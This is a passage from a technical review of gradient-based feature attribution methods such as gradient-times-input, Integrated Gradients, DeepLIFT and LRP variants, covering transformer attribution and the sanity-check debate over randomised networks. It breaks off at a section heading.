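At (3, 2) both factors are 2, so h = 4. With a zero baseline, the Rescale ratio is 2/3 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second. The derivative of the product with respect to each factor is 2. DeepLIFT gives 3 · 2/3 · 2 = 4 to x₁ and 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 to x₂, for a total of 8, twice the output. Gradient-times-input gives (6, 4), while IG gives (8/3, 4/3), which sums to the output, 4. Ancona and colleagues advise against using this form of DeepLIFT on networks like this one.

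Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) benchmarked explanations of tabular, text and image models in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*. They removed the features with the lowest scores, then separately those with the highest, and compared the model's performance in the two cases. IG did best overall and beat simpler gradient-based methods, though the results varied with the activation function and the kind of data.

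Even when the methods agree, they can all be wrong. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical unit that predicts heart attacks by computing ReLU(0.9 · x₁ − x₂), where x₁ stands for chest pain and x₂ for pain that worsens with breathing. At (1, 1) the incoming sum is −0.1, so the unit is inactive, as it is everywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient, the average gradient and the Rescale ratio are therefore all zero, and every method attributes zero to both inputs. Yet without x₂ the output would be 0.9. In the fully connected networks examined in the paper, an average of 49 per cent of neurons took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect.

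### A theorem about any method with three properties

Taimeskhanov and Garreau take a more general approach. Instead of comparing particular methods, they ask what a method's scores must look like if it has three commonly demanded properties:

- Completeness: the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model and x′ the baseline.
- Sensitivity: a feature that never affects the output always scores zero. (This is a different property from Sensitivity-n.)
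- Linearity: the scores for the model f + λg are the scores for f plus λ times the scores for g, for any number λ.

Suppose first that the model depends on a single feature. By sensitivity all the others score zero, so by completeness this feature gets the whole difference f(x) − f(x′). For a model wⱼxⱼ the difference is wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), and linearity extends this to any linear model. For a curved model we can choose a point x₀ and split f into its linear approximation at x₀ and a remainder R. The linear part has the gradient ∇f(x₀) as its weights, so the method's vector of scores, φ(x, f), must be

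φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element. If x₀ is the input and the baseline is zero, the first term is gradient-times-input.

Since x₀ can be any point, the equation alone does not tell us much. Take f(x) = x² with one feature, x = 1 and a zero baseline. Completeness fixes the score at 1. With x₀ = 1 the first term is 2 and the remainder contributes −1. With x₀ = 0 they are 0 and 1, and with x₀ = 1/2 they are 1 and 0. The first term is informative only if the remainder is small, which is why the main theorem sets a limit on it:

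‖φ(x, R)‖ ≤ L · d · M / 2

The left side is the length of the vector of remainder scores (the square root of the sum of their squares). On the right, d is the number of features, each of which lies between 0 and 1. M is the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, over all such inputs. It measures how fast the gradient can change and is zero for a linear model. L is a constant such that if the outputs of two models never differ by more than δ, their score vectors at x differ by at most L · δ. A method for which such an L exists is called Lipschitz.

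Two points in the unit cube are at most √d apart, so by Taylor's theorem the remainder R is at most M · d/2. The Lipschitz condition then turns this bound on the function into a bound on its scores.

On realistic networks the bound is usually too loose to be useful. L is at least 2, because the output of a one-feature model can go from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, which gives the feature a score of 2 even though the output stays between −1 and 1. The bound is therefore at least d · M. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so if the vector of scores has a length of 10, the theorem can rule out a remainder of the same length only if M is below about 0.00007.

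ReLU networks have no Hessian at their kinks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore smooth the network slightly over a width h and let h shrink. But the whole change in slope at a kink then happens within that width, so M grows like 1/h and the bound weakens as the smoothed network approaches the real one.

IG does not satisfy the Lipschitz condition when there are two or more features. The function sin(n²(x₁ − x₂))/n never exceeds 1/n in size, but at (1, 1) with a zero baseline IG gives the features scores of n and −n. As n grows, the function shrinks towards zero while the scores grow without limit, so no finite L is large enough. We can bound IG directly instead. The gradient changes by at most M times the distance from x, and the average distance along the path is half the distance from x to x′. IG therefore differs from the gradient at x times (x − x′) by at most M · √d/2, or about 194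 · M for the photograph. This bound is much tighter, but it still requires a nearly linear model.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that the known faults of gradient-times-input may carry over to every method with the three properties. The theorem supports this for smooth, nearly linear models but does not settle whether it holds for other models.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* divides the remainder of the Taylor expansion into terms that involve one feature and interaction terms that involve several. The methods differ in how they assign these terms to features. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives (1, 1), which sums to 2 although the output is 1. IG splits the correction for the interaction equally and returns (1/2, 1/2), while occlusion leaves it out and returns (1, 1).

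### LRP rules that favour positive contributions

Several popular forms of LRP do not reduce to gradient-times-input even on a ReLU network without biases. The z-plus rule passes relevance back only along positive contributions:

rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · (wⱼᵢxᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ (wⱼₖxₖ)⁺

where the plus sign means that negative numbers become zero. The alpha-beta rule shares out relevance among the positive and the negative contributions separately, weights the two parts by α and β, and subtracts the second from the first, with α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0 it is the z-plus rule. The gamma rule is milder. It increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before sharing out the relevance, so negative contributions still count but count for less.

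For the bias-free network f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), gradient-times-input gives (4, 7) at (2, 1). The z-plus rule assigns no relevance to the second hidden unit because its contribution to the output is negative, so the first unit receives the full relevance of 11. Each input contributes 2 to that unit, so the scores are (5.5, 5.5). If we change the second unit's output weight from −1 to −5, the output falls to 7 and gradient-times-input becomes (−4, 11). The z-plus scores become (3.5, 3.5), still equal for the two inputs.

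In a deep network, the z-plus rule can ignore much more of the model than this. Suppose that every layer has two units. The first unit in each layer passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second. The second unit passes 40 per cent to the first unit below and 60 per cent to the second. After two layers, relevance that started at the first unit is split 61 to 39, and relevance that started at the second is split 52 to 48. After five layers, it hardly matters where the relevance started, because both splits are close to 57 to 43 and differ by only a quarter of a percentage point.

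Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that this happens in general. Each backward step of the z-plus rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. Any relevance at the output then produces the same pattern at the input, up to a scale factor, which normalising the heatmap removes. The matrices in the ordinary gradient also have negative entries, so their product does not approach rank one in this way.

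To test this, Sixt and colleagues sent random relevance vectors backwards through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 200 ImageNet photographs and measured how closely the vectors aligned. For most of the modified backward rules, including z-plus and alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. The vectors did not align this way under DeepLIFT or under LRP-z, the form without ε that equals gradient-times-input on ReLU networks. The heatmaps showed the same division between methods. On VGG-16, the z-plus maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

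Some practitioners use LRP-z for the final dense layers and alpha-beta for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this combination made the maps respond to changes in the network, but Sixt and colleagues found that these changes mostly made regions of the map stronger or weaker without altering the details inside them. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained.

This failure has a different cause from input domination. The z-plus rule loses information about the model during the backward pass. Gradient-times-input keeps that information in the gradient, but multiplying by the input may then obscure it. A method can therefore pass the test of Sixt and colleagues and still produce maps that look like the input.

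*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends a more limited use of such maps, arguing that they show which information in the input the network used but do not score each feature. It notes that they have helped to expose spurious correlations. But a map that is the same for two classes cannot explain why the network preferred one of them.

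### Normalisation and attention in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of numbers. Two of their components cause problems for gradient-times-input. LayerNorm shifts a set of activations to a mean of zero and divides them by roughly their standard deviation, and attention mixes the vectors of different tokens. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) examined whether each component conserves the attribution scores, meaning that the scores at its input and output have the same sum.

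LayerNorm computes

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

where ε is again a small stabiliser. Ali and colleagues proved that the gradient-times-input scores at its input sum to only ε / (Var(x) + ε) times the sum at its output. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, scores that sum to 10 after the layer sum to about 0.0001 before it. The reason is that doubling x leaves y almost unchanged. LayerNorm is thus nearly homogeneous of degree zero, and for such a function the positive and negative products cancel.

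IG still satisfies completeness here, so it must differ from gradient-times-input, but it becomes hard to compute. If the baseline is zero and x affects the rest of the network only through the LayerNorm, y reaches 95 per cent of its final value in the first 1 per cent of the path. Sampling the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points would miss nearly all the change.

Attention gives each token j the weighted average yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ. A softmax computes the weights pᵢⱼ from matching scores qᵢⱼ, which depend on the tokens. A token therefore affects the average through both its content and the weights, and the gradient counts both effects. Ali and colleagues showed that, for centred inputs, the sum of the attribution scores changes by twice the covariance between the matching scores and the tokens, multiplied by the gradient at yⱼ and summed over j. This covariance is unlikely to be zero because the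 matching scores are functions of the tokens.

Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the divisor in LayerNorm as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient-times-input as usual. On a transformer that classified film reviews and another that classified MNIST digits, the new scores summed to nearly the model's output. The remaining differences probably came from biases. On MNIST, the sums of the ordinary gradient-times-input scores were almost anticorrelated with the output.

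The remedy also improved the ranking of the features, but by less. Ali and colleagues started from empty inputs, added features in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On the film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, the area under this curve was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for gradient-times-input and 0.908 for the remedy. It was 0.907 with the LayerNorm change alone and 0.855 with the attention change alone. On MNIST the area rose only from 0.942 to 0.948, so scores with badly wrong sums can still rank the features well.

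AttnLRP, a later method, also passes relevance back through the attention weights and the softmax. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues compared it with Ali and colleagues' method, which they call CP-LRP. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews, removed one token at a time, and recorded the change in the logit. This leave-one-out score is based on the same idea as occlusion.

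| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The result for IG differs sharply from that of Ancona and colleagues, who found that all the methods agreed with occlusion on a shallow network for IMDB reviews. In BERT, leaving out the softmax step helped most in the middle and later layers. But leave-one-out is only one standard, and it misses the joint effects of words. When You and colleagues instead removed tokens in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST and slightly worse on IMDB. They also tested only one language model, and hiding a token may give the model an input unlike anything in its training data.

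AttnLRP's scores depend on how a programmer writes the model. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), AttnLRP splits the relevance of 24 equally at each multiplication. Computing (x₁x₂)x₃ gives the scores (6, 6, 12), but computing x₁(x₂x₃) gives (12, 6, 6). Gradient-times-input gives each input 24 in both cases. These scores match leave-one-out but sum to 72 instead of 24. IG gives each input 8.

### Changing the backward pass inside a language model

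Attribution patching applies the product to activations inside a model. It multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by the gradient, which gives a fast estimate of the effect of replacing that activation and rerunning the model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. It treats attention weights and LayerNorm divisors as constants, as Ali and colleagues do, and halves the relevance at multiplicative gates. For the activation functions GELU and SiLU, it uses f(z)/z in place of the slope. Both functions pass through the origin, and the ratio stays between 0 and 1, whereas for a sigmoid it grows without bound near z = 0.

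RelP was tested on sentences in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. The test used 100 pairs of prompts and eight language models, and compared estimates from RelP and attribution patching with the effects of actually replacing the activations. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, which process each token separately, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods multiply by the same change in activation, so the whole improvement came from the backward pass, and the activation factor alone cannot have determined the pattern of these scores.

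The gains were smaller for the outputs of attention layers, and users have to choose suitable rules for each architecture. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, RelP found groups of internal features that explained the model's behaviour about as well as those found by IG, which needed ten steps. *Matryoshka attribution* describes both RelP and AttnLRP as gradient-times-input with manual changes to backpropagation. Its own method is trained to identify the components a model needs for a task. On a benchmark for locating such components, it outperformed all the gradient-based methods it was compared with.

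## Why the product keeps the input's pattern, especially for sparse inputs

The comparison of RelP with attribution patching showed that an input factor does not always set the pattern of a map. To see what the input factor does on its own, Adebayo and colleagues ran an experiment without a network. They took a photograph x from ImageNet, drew two vectors of random numbers, u and v, and multiplied each by the photograph, pixel by pixel. The products simulate the gradient-times-input maps of two models whose gradients are unrelated.

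They drew the random vectors from a truncated normal distribution and from a uniform one, and compared the two products as the noise increased. The photograph dominated the products even when the random vectors changed drastically. The random vectors alone cannot explain the resemblance, because when Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of pure Gaussian noise masks, all four of their similarity measures were within 0.002 of zero.

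The experiment shows what multiplication does when the gradient contains no information about the image, but a trained network's gradient usually contains some. Adebayo and colleagues therefore conclude only that when gradients look noisy, as they often do, product methods may return mostly the input.

### The factor that varies more sets the ranking

An absolute map ranks the features by the size of xᵢ · gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

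log|xᵢgᵢ| = log|xᵢ| + log|gᵢ|

If one term varies much more across the features than the other, the ranking follows that term. The base-10 logarithms of the two investments, 100,000 and 1,000 dollars, are 5 and 3. Those of their coefficients, 1.05 and 10, are 0.02 and 1, so the sums are 5.02 and 4. The first investment ranks higher because its amount adds 2 more to its sum than the second's does, while its coefficient adds only 0.98 less. The overall size of the gradients doesn't affect the ranking, because multiplying them all by 1,000 adds 3 to every sum.

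For two features, i outranks j when |xᵢ|/|xⱼ| is greater than |gⱼ|/|gᵢ|. Suppose the gradients are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same variance. The ratio of two such numbers follows a Cauchy distribution, so if xᵢ is K times as large as xⱼ, feature i ranks higher with probability

(2/π) · arctan(K)

This is 50 per cent for K = 1, 70 per cent for K = 2, 94 per cent for K = 10 and 99.4 per cent for K = 100.

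We can extend this to a whole map. If the gradients are independent of the input, the correlation between log|xu| and log|xv| is

s²ₓ / (s²ₓ + s²g)

where sₓ and s_g are the standard deviations of log|x| and log|g|. For Gaussian gradients, s_g is about 1.11 in natural logarithms, which corresponds to a factor of about 3. The correlation therefore exceeds one half once the inputs typically vary by more than a factor of 3.

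A zero input is the extreme case, since its product with any finite gradient is zero. *SmoothGrad* gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the product map can never highlight the ball.

The same arithmetic applies to activations inside a network. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, consider a neuron with random Gaussian weights that receives a group of large activations and a group of small ones. Every large activation is at least K times every small one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the small group's total exceeds it with a probability of at most

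1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π

where γ is the square root of the number of small activations divided by the number of large ones. With K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3 per cent. With a hundred small activations for every large one it rises to 25 per cent, so many weak inputs can together outweigh a few strong ones.

Binder and colleagues use this result to defend maps that follow large activations. Such activations probably contribute more to the output, even under random weights, so an accurate map of contributions has to show that. They argue that the same holds for Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over all possible orders and need no gradient. But a correct map of contributions may still reveal little about the model.

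### White strokes on a black background

An input is sparse if most of its values are zero. To measure how much sparsity alone makes two maps agree, suppose that a fraction p of the pixels equal 1 and the rest equal 0. Let u and v be two independent noise maps, with each pixel drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume the image is large enough that averages over the pixels match their expected values.

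We start with the Pearson correlation of the absolute maps x · |u| and x · |v|, which measures how closely the scores in one map follow a straight-line function of the scores in the other. The mean of |u| is √k, where k = 2/π ≈ 0.64. Each map then has mean p√k and mean square p, so its variance is p − kp². The product of the two maps has mean kp, so their covariance is kp − kp². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

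Pearson correlation = k(1 − p) / (1 − kp)

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. We scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1 and give tied pixels their average rank. The zero pixels all tie at (1 − p)/2. The nonzero pixels spread evenly between 1 − p and 1, and their average rank is exactly 1/2 higher than that of the zero pixels. This gap between the groups adds p(1 − p)/4 to the variance of the ranks, and the spread among the nonzero pixels adds p³/12. The two maps share the gap, but the order of the nonzero pixels is random in each. The correlation is therefore the gap's share of the variance:

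Spearman correlation = 3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²)

Both correlations are zero in signed maps, because where one map has a positive score, the other is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score.

| Fraction of nonzero pixels, p | Pearson, absolute | Spearman, absolute | Either, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.985 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0 |

The row for 0.19 corresponds to MNIST. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (Graham, 2014) gives an average of 150 nonzero pixels out of 784, or 19 per cent. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports an average sparsity of 0.813 for black-and-white versions of the digits, ranging from 0.751 to 0.9. (Its formula defines sparsity as the share of nonzero pixels, but it describes the images as mostly empty, so these figures must be the share of zeros.) Over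 this range, the Spearman correlation stays above 0.97 even though the two gradients are unrelated. This helps explain why trained and random networks can produce absolute maps of MNIST digits that rank the pixels very similarly.

The two measures differ because the Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the scores, not their sizes. On a sparse image, it is high mostly because the background ranks below the strokes in both maps, and its value is the same for any continuous distribution of gradients. The Pearson correlation also depends on how unequal the gradients are, because k is the squared mean of |u| divided by the mean of u². *SmoothGrad* reports that a few pixels typically have much larger gradients than the rest. If one pixel in a hundred had gradients 20 times as large as the others, k would fall from 0.64 to 0.18. At p = 0.19, the Pearson correlation would then fall from 0.59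 to 0.15, while the Spearman correlation would stay at 0.985.

*SmoothGrad* recommends capping extreme values at about the 99th percentile before displaying a map, because otherwise the map may be almost entirely black. Capping makes the rest of the map visible, but it also removes much of the variation that came from the gradient.

### Whether the shared zeros should count

In *A Note about*, a reply to an early version of Adebayo and colleagues' work, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) simulated the effect of shared zeros. They drew pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, and set the same entries to zero in both. With half the entries at zero, the Spearman correlation was above 0.8, consistent with the 0.86 in the table. They regard this high correlation as an artefact of the black baseline and suggest comparing only the pixels that differ from that baseline.

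In the model with values of 0 and 1, comparing only the nonzero pixels removes the agreement completely, because those pixels all have the same input factor. Real digits also contain grey pixels, so some agreement remains. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied MNIST images by random vectors and compared only the nonzero pixels, the absolute maps still had an average Spearman correlation of 0.424, because grey levels vary within the strokes.

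A statistical test of whether the model affects the scores can reasonably leave out the shared zeros, because those pixels would agree under any two models. But a person looking at a heatmap sees the whole image, including the empty background that gives the digit its shape, so the shared zeros are a large part of why the heatmap looks like the input.

When two signed maps have zero correlation, a positive score at a pixel in one does not predict a positive score there in the other, but the background is still blank in both. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows gradient-times-input maps for several logits of one trained MNIST network, with positive scores in red and negative scores in blue. The input is a handwritten 3, and the 3 is clearly visible in every map, including those for other digits. The maps differ in their colours, which a reader looking only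 at the outline would miss.

### Photographs with few zeros

The correlation is usually lower for photographs. For any image with nonnegative pixel values and the same Gaussian noise, the Pearson correlation of the absolute maps is

k · Var(x) / (Var(x) + (1 − k) · mean(x)²)

The correlation depends on how much the brightness varies relative to its mean. It is only 0.26 if the pixels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and zero if every pixel has the same brightness.

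But people look at regions of a photograph rather than individual pixels. Suppose the image consists of patches of 5 by 5 pixels, each with uniform brightness, and we compare the two maps by their average in each patch. Averaging over 25 pixels removes much of the noise in |u| but keeps the brightness, which is constant within a patch. With the same mean and standard deviation as before, the correlation between the maps rises from 0.26 to 0.90. A photograph can therefore remain recognisable in the product even when the individual scores correlate only weakly with pixel brightness. Averaging a signed map would also cancel positive scores against negative ones, so the absolute display preserves more of the image.

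The averaging works only if the gradients of neighbouring pixels are close to independent. If the gradient has large patches, they also survive the averaging and can compete with the image. Binder and colleagues note that the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, and that gradient-times-input inherits this. *SmoothGrad* reports that the partial derivatives at a single pixel fluctuate strongly even when the image changes too slightly for a person to notice.

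Gradient-times-input suppresses black areas only when black is encoded as 0. Many networks receive pixels scaled from −1 to 1, so the method suppresses mid-grey areas instead. Moving the zero point changes which parts of the same photograph stand out.

### When the gradient itself follows the input

The gradient can also contain the input's pattern, although we have so far assumed that it is independent of the input. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. Inside a uniform area, the units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at edges because the pattern of active units changes.

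For example, suppose a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, and each unit computes the ReLU of a pixel minus twice the one to its left. Two neighbouring 1s give −1 and two neighbouring 3s give −3, so those units are inactive. Only the unit at the edge is active, with 3 − 2 · 1 = 1. The gradient therefore marks the edge even before it is multiplied by the input, with a value of −2 at the last dark pixel, 1 at the first bright pixel and 0 everywhere else.

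Removing the input factor would therefore not remove all the input's influence in this network. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but their derivation covers only one such layer.

Dependence between the input and the gradient can also reduce the input's influence on the product. In the Lorenz-63 forecasts, for example, large gradients coincided with small inputs. The variance of log|xg| then includes a negative covariance term, and neither the spread of log|x| nor that of log|g| predicts the ranking on its own.

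### One-hot inputs

A sparse input does not always dominate the product. For example, a one-hot encoding of a DNA sequence represents each position by four numbers, a 1 for the letter that is present (A, C, G or T) and a 0 for each of the others. Three quarters of the values are zero, but every position contains exactly one 1.

The input factor therefore cannot give one position more weight than another. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, gradient-times-input on such data gives the gradient for the letter that is present. The input determines which of the four gradients appears, and its size comes from the model. *Large-scale data-driven pre-trained DNA models enhance performance across diverse genomics tasks* uses gradient-times-input this way to find the parts of a sequence that matter most for a model's predictions.

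Correlating absolute maps over all four rows can be misleading. With independent random gradients, the Spearman correlation is 0.97, by the formula for p = 0.25, only because both maps come from the same sequence. With one score per position, the correlation is zero.

*Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (2022) applies the same idea to individual characters, multiplying the absolute gradient by the one-hot input. It contrasts this with images, where the brighter of two pixels with equal gradients counts as more important.

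Language models usually turn each token into an embedding. If we multiply a token's embedding by its gradient, element by element, and add up the products, we get the same score as with the one-hot encoding, because the chain rule makes the gradient for the one-hot entry equal to that sum. A token with a long embedding can therefore get a large score, but the model learned that length in training. The embedding counts as part of the gradient in the one-hot view and as part of the input in the embedding view.

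A bag-of-words encoding behaves more like a digit image. It has one number for every word in the vocabulary, usually the word's count in the text. A word that occurs 20 times then has an input factor 20 times that of a word that occurs once, so the rarer word needs a gradient more than 20 times as large to rank higher. Absent words always score zero, even if the model relies on their absence. If the encoding records only presence or absence and the display shows only the words in the text, every displayed word has a factor of 1, so the input doesn't affect their ranking.

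One-hot maps can also be noisy because a network trained on one-hot sequences never encounters inputs whose four numbers at a position do not add up to 1. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* explains that the network's behaviour on such inputs is therefore arbitrary but still affects the gradient. For example, if one linear model gives the letters at a position the weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and another uses (5, 3, 3, 3) with a bias that is lower by 3, both make the same prediction for every possible sequence. However, an A at this position scores 2 under the first model and 5 under the second. Subtracting the mean of the four gradients gives 1.5 in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended a similar correction to the first layer's weights in 2016.

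### A DNA pattern missed for another reason

The DNA experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues used 200-letter sequences and two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Each negative example contained only one of the patterns, once or twice. The convolutional network learned the task well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but gradient-times-input missed GATA.

The input factor cannot be responsible, because it was 1 for every letter of GATA and CAGATG. Shrikumar and colleagues blame zero gradients, which their 2017 paper describes as saturation. They illustrate the problem there with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1), both gradients are zero, so both products are zero. Removing either input alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

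Saturation may not be the whole explanation. In 2017 they repeated the experiment with the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. They multiplied the gradient by the input's difference from the average letter frequencies, so the factor was 0.7 for an A or a T and 0.8 for a C or a G, and still hardly varied between positions. Gradient-times-input sometimes missed TAL1 in sequences that contained both patterns, and so did IG and DeepLIFT Rescale, although both were designed to handle saturation.

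Another possible cause given in the paper is that a network that requires both patterns computes something like the smaller of two signals, min(x₁, x₂). The gradient is (1, 0) all along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), so gradient-times-input, IG and Rescale all return (2, 0) at (2, 3), although the output would also fall to zero without x₂. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, gives each input a score of 1. In the simulation, using this rule in the fully connected layer recovered the missing TAL1 patterns.

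## Tests on networks with random weights or random labels

The previous experiment used random vectors in place of a network's gradients. Adebayo and colleagues also tested real networks. In the parameter randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared its maps before and after. In the label randomisation test, they compared the maps of a normally trained network with those of one trained on shuffled labels. In both tests, the bird or digit in the input stayed visible in the gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients (IG) maps. Other researchers have since argued that this result depends partly on how Adebayo and colleagues displayed and compared the maps, and on the tasks they chose.

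### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, with random values, one block of layers at a time from the output to the input. Each step also replaced the block's biases and batch-normalisation variables, so after 17 steps the network retained nothing it had learned. They did the same to two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, that recognised about 99 per cent of the MNIST test digits. They also tested versions of these two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

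Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were the Spearman rank correlations of the absolute and of the signed maps. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images window by window, using the means, variances and covariance of the values in each window. The fourth is the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record how strongly and in which direction the brightness changes in each part of an image. (These gradients are differences between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of the network.) In comparisons of Gaussian noise with gradient-times-input or IG maps of photographs, all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero, so none is high by default.

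The plain-gradient maps changed considerably as the weights became random. In the gradient-times-input and IG maps, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomised. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the bird's outline in the gradient-times-input maps as always visible, with clear edges despite growing noise. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity reflected this resemblance, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On Inception v3, the signed curves for the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and IG coincided, so by this measure multiplying by the input made no difference.

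Adebayo and colleagues published these results as curves. Sundararajan and Taly put the absolute rank correlation for integrated gradients on the convolutional MNIST network at nearly 1.0.

In a variant of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a single layer and left the others trained. The maps from both methods again showed the structure of the input. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* repeated both versions on VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. Its gradient-times-input maps showed the bird in the input image whichever single layer was randomised, and also when several blocks were randomised. The LRP maps for VGG-16, a similar network, also showed the bird.

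### Shuffled labels

A network with random weights cannot classify anything, so it differs from a trained network in nearly every respect. The label randomisation test instead uses a network that has learned to fit its training labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images and trained networks until they matched more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorising the images, and they did no better than chance on test images. Adebayo and colleagues then compared these networks' attribution maps with those of normally trained networks for the same test images.

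The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. In the gradient-times-input and IG maps, many scores changed sign, but the digit was still clearly visible. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, and similar on Fashion-MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an analyst relying on visual inspection could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, a version of AlexNet learned shuffled MNIST labels with over 98 per cent accuracy, and a handwritten 3 was still visible in its gradient-times-input map.

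A digit-shaped map can be correct for a network trained on random labels, because memorising digits also requires using their strokes. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the map's outline whether a network has learned to recognise digits or has only memorised them.

### Whether the signs should count

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already reported the results for random weights in a shorter paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They took the absolute value of every attribution score, then averaged the rank correlations over 200 images from each dataset. Sundararajan and Taly objected to taking absolute values and repeated the test with IG on 50 MNIST digits. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero as the weights became random.

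When they kept absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation fell sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. They got a similar correlation, 0.424, for digits multiplied by random vectors, so the input factor alone produces about as much agreement as remained within the strokes.

Sundararajan and Taly also criticise maps that show absolute scores. When they used separate colours for positive and negative scores, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the weights became random. The trained network's scores covered whole strokes, while those of the random networks looked disjointed. The sum of the IG scores also approached zero as the weights became random, but scaling each map to the full range of brightness hides this change. After scaling, a map whose scores sum to 0.1 can look as bright as one whose scores sum to 10.

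Adebayo and colleagues address these concerns in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reports signed correlations and includes two-colour maps. They accept that random weights disrupt the signs, but maintain that viewers would still not notice the difference and that the sum of the scores does not affect how people perceive a map. Taking absolute values cannot explain the high SSIM and HOG similarity on ImageNet, because Adebayo and colleagues computed both from signed maps.

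These two measures can still miss changes of sign. The HOG function they used treats a change from dark to light like one from light to dark, so multiplying a whole map by −1 would leave its histograms unchanged. SSIM gives each pair of windows A and B the score

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ stands for the mean, σ² for the variance, σ_AB for the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are almost blank in a window, the constants outweigh everything else and the score is close to 1. Areas that are blank in both maps therefore raise the average, whatever happens to the signs elsewhere.

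The two sides agree on most of the numbers but disagree about what users conclude from a heatmap, which neither side measured. Sundararajan and Taly call for more work on how viewers interpret the maps, and Adebayo and colleagues note that researchers still lack a good measure of perceived visual similarity.

### The choice of task

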